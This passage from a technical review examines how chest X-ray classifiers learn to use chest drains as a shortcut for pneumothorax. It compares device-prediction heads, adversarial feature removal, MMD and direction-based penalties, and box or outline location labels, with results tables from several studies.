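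The tube network was instead used to exclude treated patients from a search for pneumothoraces that radiologists had missed. The system flagged a study only if the image seemed to show a pneumothorax, the tube network found no tube and the report did not mention a pneumothorax. It flagged 62 of 20,000 studies, and a radiologist confirmed nine missed cases. The tube network had an AUROC of 0.977 for standard chest tubes and 0.987 for thinner pigtail catheters, so it could reliably exclude most treated patients.

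Suppressing pneumothorax alerts when the device head detects a drain avoids false alarms in patients with drains, even if the pneumothorax score depends on the drain. This filter cannot correct a score that is too low because a drain is absent, so the developer should set the pneumothorax threshold using only patients without drains. The filter also prevents the system from flagging a new pneumothorax in a patient who already has a drain.

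### Can training on many findings create shortcuts?

Seah and colleagues see training on many findings as protection against shortcuts, but Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) argue in *RoentMod* that it can create them. A network that predicts many findings may learn general signs of severe illness, because these help with several predictions. One finding can then raise the score for another.

RoentMod is an image generator that adds a finding to a real radiograph. Researchers used it to add one of six findings to radiographs that had none: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (oedema), pleural effusion, pneumonia, a hernia or a lung mass. They then checked whether four existing models gave higher scores for the other five findings than before.

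In all four models, adding one finding changed the scores for others. In ElixrB, a Google model, added findings raised the pneumonia and oedema scores by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+, another large model, was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its other scores by 20 to 58 points. The remaining two models had the same network design, but scores changed less in the one trained only on NIH images than in the one trained on several datasets. This suggests that the training data matters as well as the number of findings.

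Some of these increases were probably correct, because radiologists who read the generated images saw an enlarged heart in 92% of those meant to add only oedema, and in 35–50% of those meant to add one of the other findings. The test also included no models trained on a single finding, so it cannot show that training on many findings caused the problem, and it did not cover pneumothorax or devices. However, the models already predicted all six findings separately, so the results make it doubtful that giving a finding its own label stops it from affecting the other scores.

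Cooke and colleagues then trained a new network on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 synthetic ones. They compared it with an existing network of the same design that had learned only from real NIH images:

| Finding | AUROC, NIH images | AUROC, PadChest images |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 → 0.96 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.84 → 0.85 |
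| Pneumonia | 0.74 → 0.80 | 0.67 → 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.85 |

The gains were mostly smaller on images from PadChest, which neither network had seen in training. The older network also had a different training procedure and a different selection of NIH images, so the synthetic images may not explain the whole improvement.

In the generator test, unrelated findings affected the new network's scores much less, but the network was slightly overcorrected. It tended to score a finding too low when another was present, because each synthetic image added only one finding. Similarly, if a developer adds many synthetic images of drains without pneumothorax but none with both, the network may learn to treat a drain as evidence against pneumothorax.

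### The missing comparison

*Interactive image diagnosis using test-time backpropagation from the auxiliary task* (2026) compared networks with and without extra heads on the same breast and lung image data. The extra heads described features of a lesion, such as its shape or margin. They generally made the detection of malignant lesions more accurate, but some brought no gain, such as the shape head on one mammography dataset. The comparison did not measure dependence on a shortcut.

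No published study appears to have trained the same network on the same radiographs with and without a support-device head and then measured how much the disease score depends on the device. A first experiment would be easy to run on CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR, because both already have a "support devices" label. That label does not separate drains from pacemakers and other hardware, so a proper test would need drain labels.

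Such a test could compare standard and balanced training, each with and without a drain head. The most useful measures would be misaligned AUROC and both within-stratum AUROCs, calculated on images with expert drain labels in all four groups. If the argument from the loss is right, adding the drain head to standard training will not raise misaligned AUROC at any value of λ unless it also improves detection of the disease.

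## Removing device information or penalising its use

A device-prediction head trains the encoder to make drains easier to detect. Reversing the sign of its loss should instead train the encoder to remove drain information from its features, so the disease head can no longer use it. A milder approach leaves that information in the features but adds a penalty when the disease score changes with it. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on other shortcuts, such as the patient's sex or the X-ray view, so there is little evidence on devices.

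### Training the encoder to hide drains

Adversarial removal keeps the two heads from the previous section. The device head still learns to detect drains by minimising L_device, but the encoder and the disease head now minimise

L = L_disease − λ L_device.

Because of the minus sign, the encoder's loss falls when the device head does badly. The setting λ controls how much this counts.

Developers usually implement this with gradient reversal, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016. In ordinary training, each head's gradient passes back to the encoder and changes the encoder's weights to lower that head's loss. A reversal layer between the encoder and the device head passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by −λ. The same update then makes the device head better at detecting drains and the encoder's features less useful for that task.

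The device head can always ignore the features and give every image the same score. In the invented training set, where 19% of images show a drain, its loss is then 0.49. If removal works, L_device settles near this value. A higher loss means that the device head has not adapted to recent changes in the encoder. For example, the encoder may have flipped the sign of a drain feature. The head then gives confident but wrong scores, even though the features still contain the drain information and a small adjustment would let the head classify the images perfectly.

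The usual remedy is to update the device head more often than the encoder. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and DeGrave (2020) trained the adversary on the whole dataset before each single-batch update of the disease network.

### Which kind of independence

Removing information about the drain from the features can also remove information about the disease, because the two occur together. In the invented set, 79% of patients with drains have pneumothorax, against 6% of the others, so features that contain only the disease status still predict the drain with an AUROC of 0.86. The encoder can therefore reduce the device head to chance only by losing some information about the disease.

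Making a model's score independent of whether a drain is present can limit its accuracy. Suppose half the images show a drain, and pneumothorax is present in 75% of the images with drains and 25% of those without. If the score is independent of the drain, any threshold gives the same share r of positive decisions in both groups. This share differs from the share of patients with pneumothorax by |0.75 − r| in the group with drains and |r − 0.25| in the group without, and each group's error rate is at least as large as that difference. The average of the two error rates is therefore at least 25%, however well the network can detect pneumothorax from the lungs.

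In the invented dataset, the model's minimum error rate is 14%. To reach it, the model would classify only 6% of patients with drains as positive and so miss about 138 of their 150 pneumothoraces. A network that detects only drains has a lower error rate, 9%.

Requiring scores to be independent of drains within each disease class, the equalized odds condition from earlier, has no such limit. A perfect detector satisfies it because it gives every patient with pneumothorax the same high score and every other patient the same low score. Patients with drains get the high score more often, but only because they are more likely to have pneumothorax.

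A developer can aim for this second kind of independence in two ways. The first is to weight or sample the images so that drains and disease are unrelated in the training data, as in the section on balancing. Disease status then doesn't help the device head predict the drain, so removing disease information from the features would not make the head less accurate. The second is to give the device head the true disease label as an extra input. The encoder can then make the head less accurate only by removing information about the drain that the label doesn't already provide.

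Neither method works when every pneumothorax image has a drain and no other image does. There are no misaligned images to weight, and the device head can predict the drain perfectly from the disease label alone, so its gradient has nothing to change in the encoder. If the device head is not given the disease label, the two heads learn the same task. If they also have the same design, their losses are equal and the encoder minimises (1 − λ) L_disease. This is weakened standard training when λ is below 1, but it destroys the disease information when λ is above 1.

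### Matching feature distributions

Removal does not require a second network. A distance penalty compares the features of images with and without drains directly and adds the difference between them to the loss. The most common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It rests on a kernel, a measure of similarity k(a, b) that equals 1 when two images have identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

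average k among images with drains + average k among images without − 2 × average k between the two kinds.

Suppose a single feature equals 1 for every image with a drain and 0 for every other image, and the kernel is k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²/2). The squared MMD is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.79. It would be 0 if the two distributions were the same. With a suitable kernel it is 0 only in that case, so it can detect differences in spread and shape as well as in the average.

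Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, combined this penalty with weighting. They applied the prevalence-preserving weights from the section on balancing to both the disease loss and the MMD. They proved that the penalty without weights generally reduces accuracy, for the reason shown in the calculation above. With weights, the best possible model already ignores the shortcut, so in theory the penalty does not reduce accuracy. It can even help when data are scarce, because it rules out many models that would fit the training images by chance.

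They tested the method on CheXpert images with pneumonia as the disease and sex as the shortcut. In the training data, 90% of the women and 10% of the men had pneumonia. One test set kept this link and the other removed it:

| Training | AUROC, same link | AUROC, no link |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Weighting only | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| MMD without weighting | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| MMD within each disease class, no weighting | 0.73 | 0.71 |
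| MMD with weighting | 0.85 | 0.75 |

The standard network is a poor baseline. Because 30% of the training images showed pneumonia, a network detecting only sex would have an AUROC of 0.86 when the link between sex and pneumonia holds. Networks can recognise sex on a radiograph almost perfectly, so the standard network's score of 0.71 suggests that it was poorly trained rather than that it relied mainly on the shortcut.

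Weighting alone is the fairer comparison. Adding the MMD to it raised AUROC in the test without the link from 0.69 to 0.75, about three times the standard error of the difference over five runs. The score evidently still depended on sex, because its AUROC fell from 0.85 in the test with the link to 0.75 in the test without it. A score independent of sex within each disease class would have the same AUROC in both.

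Matching within each disease class gave the steadiest results, but not the best. Makar and colleagues suspect that batches are too small for this kind of matching. In the invented set, a random batch of 32 images contains on average only about one disease-free image with a drain, which is too few to estimate a distribution.

An MMD that is small on the training images may be larger on new ones. The team therefore discarded every model whose MMD on validation images was significantly above zero, then picked the most accurate of the rest. If the validation set has few misaligned images, a model can pass this check because there are too few to detect a difference.

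### Results for X-ray view and patient sex

Janizek and colleagues tried to make a pneumonia score independent of the X-ray view. They trained on CheXpert, where pneumonia was more common in PA images (3.9%) than in AP images (2.1%). Elsewhere the link usually runs the other way, because sicker patients tend to have AP images taken at the bedside. Their adversary saw only the final score, not the features, since the score is what has to be independent. The team compared this with several simpler methods and also tested the networks on MIMIC-CXR, from another hospital:

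| Training | AUROC, CheXpert | AUROC, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.791 | 0.703 |
| Adversarial | 0.747 | 0.739 |
| View as an extra input, set to its average for testing | 0.793 | 0.715 |
| AP images dropped to equalise prevalence | 0.684 | 0.689 |
| Weighted sampling | 0.685 | 0.648 |

Adversarial training lowered AUROC by 0.044 at the original hospital and raised it by 0.036 at the other, as one would expect if it removed a shortcut that works only at the original hospital. The model's dependence on the view did fall, because the adversary could no longer predict the view from the score better than chance. The size of the drop at the original hospital is uncertain because that test had only 100 images with pneumonia.

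The weak results for balancing are less convincing. Dropping images removed 35% of the training data, which could explain the fall. But weighting should hardly change what a network learns here, because prevalence differed little between views. The weights were only about 0.6 and 1.15 for pneumonia images and close to 1 for the others. The low AUROC may come from some other aspect of the training, and it varied considerably between runs.

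Balancing did much better in a benchmark from *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, February 2026). Müller and Berens trained networks to detect pleural effusion on CheXpert images, again with patient sex as the shortcut rather than a device. They selected the training images so that 95% showed either a man with effusion or a woman without. One test set had no link between sex and effusion. Another reversed the link from training, so 95% of its images were misaligned and its AUROC is close to misaligned AUROC.

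Besides rebalancing and gradient reversal, the benchmark includes methods that split the features into two parts, one for the disease and one for sex. A penalty then discourages any statistical dependence between the parts. Three versions measure the dependence by distance correlation, by an estimate of mutual information from an additional network, or by MMD. The last column of the table shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the disease features, with 50% as chance:

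| Training | AUROC, no link | AUROC, link reversed | Sex predicted from disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Adversarial, rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Distance correlation, rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |
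| MMD | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% |
| MMD, rebalancing | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% |

Rebalancing alone raised AUROC on the reversed set from 0.46 to 0.84, and no other method was clearly better. Adversarial training reached only 0.64, or 0.72 with rebalancing. The mutual information method worked without rebalancing but needed many more training steps, because its additional network has to adapt as the encoder changes. Müller and Berens conclude from all their datasets that combining rebalancing with distance correlation works best, but on CheXpert this improved AUROC by at most 0.01 over rebalancing alone.

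Makar and colleagues used MMD to compare the features of two groups of patients, whereas the benchmark uses it to compare the two parts of the same image's features. Two parts can have the same distribution and still be completely dependent. For example, if one is an exact copy of the other, the MMD is zero. The benchmark's poor results for MMD therefore do not count against the method of Makar and colleagues.

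It is unclear how far these results apply to drains. Sex affects the appearance of the whole chest, whereas a drain is a small object, so removing information about it might do less damage to the encoder's other features. But a drain often lies right beside the pleural air, which might make the two harder to separate. Few researchers have tried adversarial removal on devices. Kina and Petersen include it in their benchmark on drains, which a later section covers. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the coding agent combined gradient reversal with balancing and other changes.

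### Present in the features or used by the score

After rebalancing, sex was still fairly easy to predict from the disease features, at 67%. Adding distance correlation cut this to 54% but hardly changed AUROC when the link between sex and disease was reversed, so the disease head apparently made little use of the extra information about sex.

Janizek and colleagues found that a network could recognise a patient's sex from a CheXpert radiograph with an AUROC of 0.9997, but no classifier they trained could predict sex from the pneumonia score better than chance. Men and women in the dataset had almost the same rate of pneumonia, so training to predict pneumonia did not reward the use of sex. The radiographic view could still be detected in the last-layer features after adversarial training, but it varied along a direction almost perpendicular to the one for disease.

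The standard test for drain information in a model's features is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from them whether a drain is present. A probe can succeed even if the disease score doesn't use the drain. It can also succeed when the features contain only disease status, which alone predicts the drain with an AUROC of 0.86 in the invented set. A probe should therefore be tested separately on images with and without pneumothorax.

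If a probe can't detect a device from a model's features, the device information may still be there. Suppose a feature is 0 for every image without a drain and either 1 or −1, with equal probability, for every image with one. Its average is the same in both groups, so a linear probe can't separate them. But its square identifies every drain, and the disease head, the part of the network that produces the disease score, can compute something equivalent if it has a hidden layer. The probe should therefore be at least as flexible as the disease head. It also needs enough training images, or it will fail for lack of data.

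To make a score ignore drains, training only has to stop the score from using device information. Removing that information from the encoder guarantees this, but it is stricter than necessary and has a practical drawback, because a product that also reports tubes and lines needs those features in its encoder.

### Penalising the score's response to drains

To penalise use directly, a developer first has to find out how a drain changes the features. The simplest estimate is the difference between the average features of images with and without drains. Dividing it by its length gives a direction v. If s(z) is the disease score, before conversion to a probability, for an image with features z, its sensitivity to the drain is the slope of s along v, written ∇s(z)·v. Training then minimises

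L = L_disease + λ × average of (∇s(z)·v)².

With a linear head, the score is w·z plus a constant, and the slope is w·v for every image. If inserting a drain shifts the features by δ, the score changes by w·δ, which is the drain bonus b from the toy model. The penalty pushes that bonus towards zero. It doesn't require patients with and without drains to get the same average score, so the 25% limit doesn't apply.

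The result depends on finding the right direction. *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023), which proposed this kind of penalty, showed that the weights of a good drain detector can give the wrong one. For example, one feature might be the drain signal plus noise, and a second the same noise alone. The best detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But a drain changes only the first feature. A penalty along (1, −1) forces the disease head to weight both features equally, so the disease score can still rise when a drain is present.

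The difference of averages gives the correct direction, (1, 0), in this example. Dreyer and colleagues inserted artificial marks into images and recorded how the features changed. In one network, directions based on averages had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that change (1 would be perfect), while directions taken from classifiers stayed below 0.6.

When drains and disease occur together, the difference in averages between images with and without drains also includes part of the disease's effect. In the invented set, this difference is δ + 0.73d, where d is the shift that pneumothorax causes, because the two groups' prevalences differ by 73 percentage points. A linear head that satisfies the penalty along this direction has w·δ = −0.73 w·d, so a drain lowers the score by almost three quarters of the amount by which the disease raises it. The developer can avoid this overcorrection by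 computing the averages from equal shares of diseased and disease-free images in both groups.

The penalty can also lose its effect if the encoder continues to train, because the penalty covers only one direction and the encoder may start to represent drains along another. Dreyer and colleagues prevent this by freezing the encoder up to the layer where they measure the direction. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, which also compared standard and balanced training (see the section on balancing), describes recomputing the direction at regular intervals during training instead.

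The only radiographs Dreyer and colleagues used showed children's hands, with artificially raised brightness as the shortcut. None of their images showed support devices. The closest follow-up, *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025), uses 28,878 CheXpert images with pacemaker labels from Weng and colleagues. A single direction in the features separated images with pacemakers from those without, with an AUROC of up to 0.98. It also revealed pacemakers that the labels had missed.

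AUROC depended heavily on the layer and was only 0.70 at an early layer of the same network. Drains may follow a similar pattern. Pedersen and colleagues attached 17 simple pneumothorax classifiers at successive depths of MedCLIP's image encoder. The classifiers' confidence differed between images with and without drains only in the last few blocks. But the classifiers were predicting pneumothorax, not drains, so the encoder may already have represented drains in earlier blocks.

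To test the penalty, Pahde and colleagues again used brightness; they did not test it on pacemakers. They brightened 10% of the images with an enlarged heart and no others. When they brightened all the test images, the accuracy of one standard network fell from 0.81 to 0.42. When trained with the penalty, the network was about as accurate on bright images as on normal ones.

Another tested method subtracts the brightness direction from the features of a finished model and needs no training. In a different network, this sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary images, probably because the direction also carried signs of disease. With a penalty, the head can adjust to such a loss by relying on other features.

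### A test with no misaligned training images

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports the only direct test of such penalties on drains. It used RAD-DINO, an encoder pretrained on radiographs, and trained only a linear head on the encoder's 768 features. The 1,152 training images came from CheXpert, one per patient. Half showed both pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither, so the head could match the disease labels by using either the lungs or the drain.

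Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with group-balanced data. Training the head with a penalty along the drain direction closed most of that gap. The penalty was tried in several forms, including one based on how much the score changes when one image's drain component is replaced with another's. For a linear head, all of these forms are zero exactly when w·v is zero.

Methods that delete the drain direction from the features performed similarly. This is expected with a frozen encoder and a linear head, because a head with no weight along a direction gives the same scores whether or not that direction has been deleted. The experiment therefore cannot show whether removing information or penalising its use works better.

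The penalty required misaligned images, although the head did not train on them. The team estimated the drain direction from 600 other images, 150 from each disease-device group. A developer with such a set could also use it to refit the last layer, as in deep feature reweighting, which would be a natural alternative that requires no penalty.

The team also looked for the shortcut without using drain labels to define the direction:

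1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the encoder's output as a large number of features, few of them active at once. It had 12,288 features, and the team kept the 120 that best separated pneumothorax images from the others.
2. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, looked at what each feature highlighted and rated from 0 to 10 how likely it was to mark a tube, drain, catheter or line. In a second version, the prompt did not single out tubes and asked for any cue that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax.
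3. The features with a rating of at least 8 (24 in the first version, 38 in the second) gave each of the 600 images a shortcut score. Within each disease class, the team paired high-scoring images with low-scoring ones and computed the average difference.
4. They added further directions along which the pairs differed most and penalised the whole set.

Eight directions worked better than one. With several of the penalties, the resulting models matched or exceeded balanced training.

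This method is a promising way to find unlabelled shortcuts, but the experiment still depended on drain labels. The team used them to balance the 600 images and to choose the penalty strength and number of directions, based on worst-group accuracy on validation images. The labels came from a drain detector, so they contain errors.

The test is also too small to rank the methods, with only 25 images per group, and the validation set was no larger. The rise from 33.3% is large enough to suggest that the penalties changed the model's behaviour, though a better threshold could explain part of it.

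If several directions really do work better than one, this could be because drains differ in side, course and position, and a single direction may not capture all of that variation. The training images may also contain other shortcuts. The second version picked out features including heart-monitor leads, printed text such as "portable" and the borders of the image. Balancing by drain status does not necessarily make these equally common in patients with and without pneumothorax.

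## Showing the model where the disease is

Most of the methods so far require someone to suspect a shortcut, such as drains, and then label or detect it. Location labels instead show where the disease is. A radiologist draws a box around each pneumothorax or traces its outline, and the network learns to mark the same area. Drains, monitor leads, printed text and anything else outside that area then become less useful as clues, even if nobody has suspected them.

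### How location labels weaken a shortcut

A network trained with ordinary labels gives one score to the whole image, while a segmentation network gives a score to every pixel. Each pixel has a label of 1 inside the disease outline and 0 outside, and training minimises the average loss over the pixels. The developer can turn the pixel scores into one image score, for example by taking the highest.

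A drain lies mostly outside the outline of the pneumothorax. Without outlines, treating drains as pneumothorax is an error on only 40 images in the invented training set, the disease-free ones with a drain. With outlines, marking the drain's pixels is an error on all 190 images with a drain, including the 150 that also show pneumothorax. Outlines can therefore help even when there are no misaligned images and balancing fails.

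Saab and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial images of 40 by 40 pixels. The "disease" was a faint square. The shortcut was a larger, more visible square that appeared in every diseased training image and no others. They trained the same type of network with labelled areas of different sizes, from the whole image down to the exact area of the disease. Misaligned AUROC rose as the labelled area shrank.

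They also proved, for a simplified model of such images, that when the labelled area matches the disease exactly, the shortcut's pixels within that area carry no information about the disease's pixels. The proof assumes that the shortcut and the disease never overlap, and it compares them only at the same pixel.

Outlines weaken the drain shortcut but do not remove the incentive to use it, because real networks also use the surroundings of a pixel. Suppose a spot near the top of the lung lies inside the outline in 30% of pneumothorax images. In the invented set, the chance that this spot is part of a pneumothorax is 24% if the image shows a drain and 2% if it does not. A network that cannot clearly detect the pleural line would still lower its loss by raising the score there whenever it detects a drain.

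### Boxes and outlines compared with image labels

Saab and colleagues then tested location labels on SIIM-ACR, which has 12,047 radiographs, 2,669 of them with an outlined pneumothorax. They averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds. Just Train Twice and GEORGE, which guess the disease-device groups without drain labels, served as competitors:

| Training | Ordinary AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
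|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.909 | 0.455 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.926 | 0.559 |
| GEORGE | 0.920 | 0.634 |
| Boxes | 0.924 | 0.720 |
| Outlines | 0.933 | 0.820 |

Outlines raised both AUROCs. Removing a drain bonus would by itself lower the ordinary AUROC, so the network must also have become better at finding the disease. The toy model gives a rough estimate of each change's contribution. If drains appear in 60% of pneumothorax images and 10% of the others, as Zhao and colleagues' detector found in SIIM-ACR training images, the drain bonus falls from about 1.6 with standard training to 0.6 with outlines, while the disease evidence grows from 1.5 to 1.9. Better detection alone would have raised misaligned AUROC only to about 0.57, so most of the gain seems to come from less dependence on the drain.

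If the drain rates were the same, the 1,000 test images would include about 90 untreated pneumothoraces and 80 disease-free images with a drain. The 95% interval would be about ±0.06 for outlines and ±0.08 for boxes. Chance cannot explain the gain over standard training, but the lead of outlines over boxes is less certain. The published spread of the misaligned AUROC over the three runs is 0.000 for both standard training and boxes. This looks like an error, because the ordinary AUROC of the same networks varied by 0.01 to 0.02, so the published spread doesn't help in judging the uncertainty for these two methods.

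The networks also differed in more than their location labels. Those trained with image labels used a ResNet-50, a common classifier, while those trained with boxes or outlines used a U-Net, a segmentation network, with a newer encoder and random distortions and brightness changes during training. Boxes and outlines can therefore be compared directly with each other, but some of their lead over standard training may come from the network or the distortions. Training the same U-Net with the whole image marked as positive would have shown whether it did.

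A second experiment in the study, on photographs of skin lesions, suggests that the new network is not enough by itself. Switching to a U-Net with boxes lowered misaligned AUROC from 0.359 to 0.305, and only outlines raised it, to 0.727.

The study did not include group DRO or balancing with true drain labels, so it shows only that location labels can beat methods that infer the groups. In a later comparison on SIIM-ACR by Kina and Petersen, a standard network with adjusted scores did better than the study's method, as the next section describes.

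### What location labels cost

Saab and colleagues estimate the cost of labels from the number of clicks. Once a clinician has found a pneumothorax, an image label takes one click, a box takes two clicks and an outline takes about 45. At one second per click and $100 per hour, boxes for 10,000 positive images would cost about $280 more than image labels, and outlines would cost about $12,200 more. Disease-free images need no extra work. For the 2,669 pneumothorax images in SIIM-ACR, outlines would add about $3,300.

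These figures leave out the time needed to decide where a faint pleural line runs, which could be considerable. Even so, boxes look like good value, since they achieved almost three quarters of the gain in misaligned AUROC for about 2% of the extra cost. Drain labels, at one click per image, would also cost little, about $280 for 10,000 images or less if non-experts did the work, but they only reduce the model's reliance on drains.

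The team also trained networks on fewer images. The smallest set had 600, half of them with pneumothorax. Misaligned AUROC was:

| Training images | Boxes | Outlines |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.654 | 0.656 |
| 1,100 | 0.685 | 0.701 |
| 2,200 | 0.715 | 0.749 |
| Full set | 0.720 | 0.820 |

Training with only 300 outlined pneumothoraces gave a misaligned AUROC 0.20 higher than standard training. With that few, outlines worked no better than boxes, which take fewer clicks to draw. Beyond about 2,200 images, adding more continued to improve results with outlines but not with boxes.

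Two techniques for making better use of few labels helped slightly with 600 images but not with 2,200. One adds unlabelled images and trains the network to give similar features to two distorted versions of the same image. The other pulls the features of pneumothorax pixels closer together. With 600 images, the first raised misaligned AUROC from 0.656 to 0.679 and the second raised it to 0.697, but the runs without either technique varied by 0.038.

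### Outlines at a Munich hospital

Rueckel and colleagues followed a series of industry prototypes on their 3,062 radiographs of patients lying flat. Drains were present in 74.9% of the one-sided pneumothoraces and 12.7% of the disease-free images, so the shortcut would have worked well there. The prototype described earlier, which could not tell untreated pneumothorax from disease-free images with a drain, was the intermediate version. It had already learned from outlines, but only for about half of its pneumothorax images. The final version had outlines for all of them:

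| | Intermediate version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
| Training images with pneumothorax | 4,992 | 3,993 |
| Share of these with outlines | 47% | 100% |
| Training images from the test hospital | none | 3.4% |
| AUROC, all one-sided pneumothoraces | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUROC, without drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| AUROC, with drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |

The AUROC gap between cases with and without drains shrank from 0.17 to 0.06. Part of this reduction is a ceiling effect, because AUROCs move closer together as they approach 1. On the scale of the toy model, the advantage of a drain fell from about 0.7 to 0.4, a reduction of around 40%. The gap was no longer statistically significant for pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm. It persisted for smaller ones, possibly because the team could not outline the smallest training cases and left them out.

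Rueckel and colleagues attribute the improvement to the outlines, but several other things changed between the versions:

- **Hospitals.** The intermediate version learned only from ChestX-ray14 images. For the final version, 58% of the training images came from various clinical sites, where the link between drains and pneumothorax may have been different.
- **Label quality.** Software had extracted about half of the intermediate version's pneumothorax labels from reports. Expert radiologists checked every pneumothorax image for the final version. In ChestX-ray14, wrong labels are especially common among images without a drain, so this change alone could have helped with untreated cases.
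- **Images from the test hospital.** The share of 3.4% sounds negligible, but it amounts to about 2,500 images. Judging by the size of the Munich collection, at least 250 and at most 766 of them showed pneumothorax, which is 6% to 19% of all the pneumothorax images used in training. They also included disease-free patients with drains, the group that weakens the shortcut even without outlines. The team describes splitting the collection by image, not by patient, so some patients may appear in both training and test data.

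The intermediate version gives reason for caution, because it had outlines for 2,349 pneumothoraces, about as many as Saab and colleagues had, and still failed completely on misaligned images. Its overall AUROC of 0.726 was also below the 0.778 of the best earlier network without outlines. Its other pneumothorax images had only image-level labels, and training on those still rewards use of the drain. Mixing the two kinds of label may therefore have undone much of the benefit of the outlines.

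Luo and colleagues compared boxes with image labels in *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021). They trained one network on each kind of label and tested both on 2,922 images from the same source as the training data, 4,376 NIH images and 24,536 PadChest images. Tests at other hospitals can show whether a network generalises better overall, but showing that boxes weaken the drain shortcut would also require separate results for images with and without drains.

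### A test with the pneumothorax erased

A more direct test is to remove the disease from an image and leave the drain. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) did this with an image generator, marking the pneumothorax as the area to change and the drain as an area to keep. This produced about 630 disease-free images with drains, compared with only 16 in the real test set from the CANDID-PTX collection.

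A classifier trained on CANDID-PTX with image labels correctly classified 93.3% of the real test images but only 17.9% of the edited ones, in which the drain remained but the pneumothorax did not. It wrongly reported a pneumothorax in the other 82%. A second network, trained both to classify pneumothorax and to outline pneumothoraces and drains, correctly classified 93.7% of the real images and 81.7% of the edited ones.

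The difference is large, but the second network was trained on SIIM-ACR, where drains without pneumothorax may be more common. It also learned from outlines of the drains, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of disease outlines. Traces of pneumothorax that the generator left behind may have caused some of the false alarms, although the second network's good result suggests that they were not the main cause.

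### Penalising attention outside the disease

A developer can also penalise an ordinary classifier for responding to pixels outside the outline of the disease. One method, Right for the Right Reasons, adds to the loss the squared gradient of the output with respect to those pixels. Another, ActDiff, shuffles the pixels outside the outline and penalises any difference between the model's features for the shuffled and original images.

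Parmar, Saab and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Background Information for Out of Distribution Generalization*, tested both on pneumothorax. They trained on SIIM-ACR images and tested on four sets with older patients, patients from other hospitals, or both. They also tried replacing the outline of the pneumothorax with a wider mask that covered the edges of both lungs, after finding that radiologists' eyes moved over most of the lung area. The table gives the average AUROC over the four test sets, for two sizes of the combined training and validation data:

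| Training | 1,170 images | 8,540 images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| Gradient penalty, outlines | 0.751 | 0.774 |
| ActDiff, outlines | 0.696 | 0.775 |
| Gradient penalty, lung edges | not in the main results | 0.787 |
| ActDiff, lung edges | 0.759 | 0.791 |

Neither penalty beat standard training when used with outlines. Only wider masks and more data together produced a gain, and it was small. Parmar and colleagues conclude that the area around a pneumothorax (collapsed lung) contains useful information. A pneumothorax changes how the rest of the lung looks, for instance, so keeping the network from using that area can discard real signs of disease.

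This does not contradict the results of Saab and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. The four test sets were ordinary mixtures of patients, in which a drain probably still predicted pneumothorax, so ignoring drains would lower a network's AUROC. The success of the wider mask is ambiguous for the same reason, because a drain passes through the edge of the lung and the wider mask lets the network use part of the drain again.

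In an earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) trained networks to detect pneumonia on data where 90% of the diseased images had the same X-ray view, then reversed the link between view and disease for testing. Standard training reached an AUROC of 0.20. ActDiff raised it to 0.68, but the gradient penalty reached only 0.21. When the training data had no such link, ActDiff lowered AUROC from 0.76 to 0.60.

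The gradient penalty has a weakness that may also matter for drains. A gradient measures the network's response to tiny changes in brightness. A network that confidently recognises a drain may hardly respond to such changes, even though removing the whole drain would lower its score.

Viviano and colleagues also found that heatmaps are a poor check on whether a penalty has worked. In the experiment with the X-ray view, ActDiff had the highest AUROC, but its heatmaps overlapped with the pneumonia less than those from standard training. A heatmap centred on the pleural line is therefore not enough to show that a pneumothorax score ignores drains.

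### Devices that overlap the disease

Location labels work best when the shortcut lies well away from the disease, which is only partly true of chest drains. Saab and colleagues point out that the tip of a drain often lies in the pleural air it removes, and that the drain's course gives a clue to the location of the pneumothorax. This could explain why misaligned AUROC remained below ordinary AUROC even with outlines.

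In their skin-lesion experiment, the outlining network depended most on the features that overlapped the lesion most. Hair almost always crossed the lesion, and gel bubbles did so in about half of the images that had them. The network depended least on dark image corners, which rarely touched the lesion. Boxes covered roughly 50% more of the image than outlines and so took in more of every shortcut, which is probably why they brought no improvement. A tight box around a thin rim of pleural air can include a long stretch of drain, so outlines are safer where the air and the drain run side by side.

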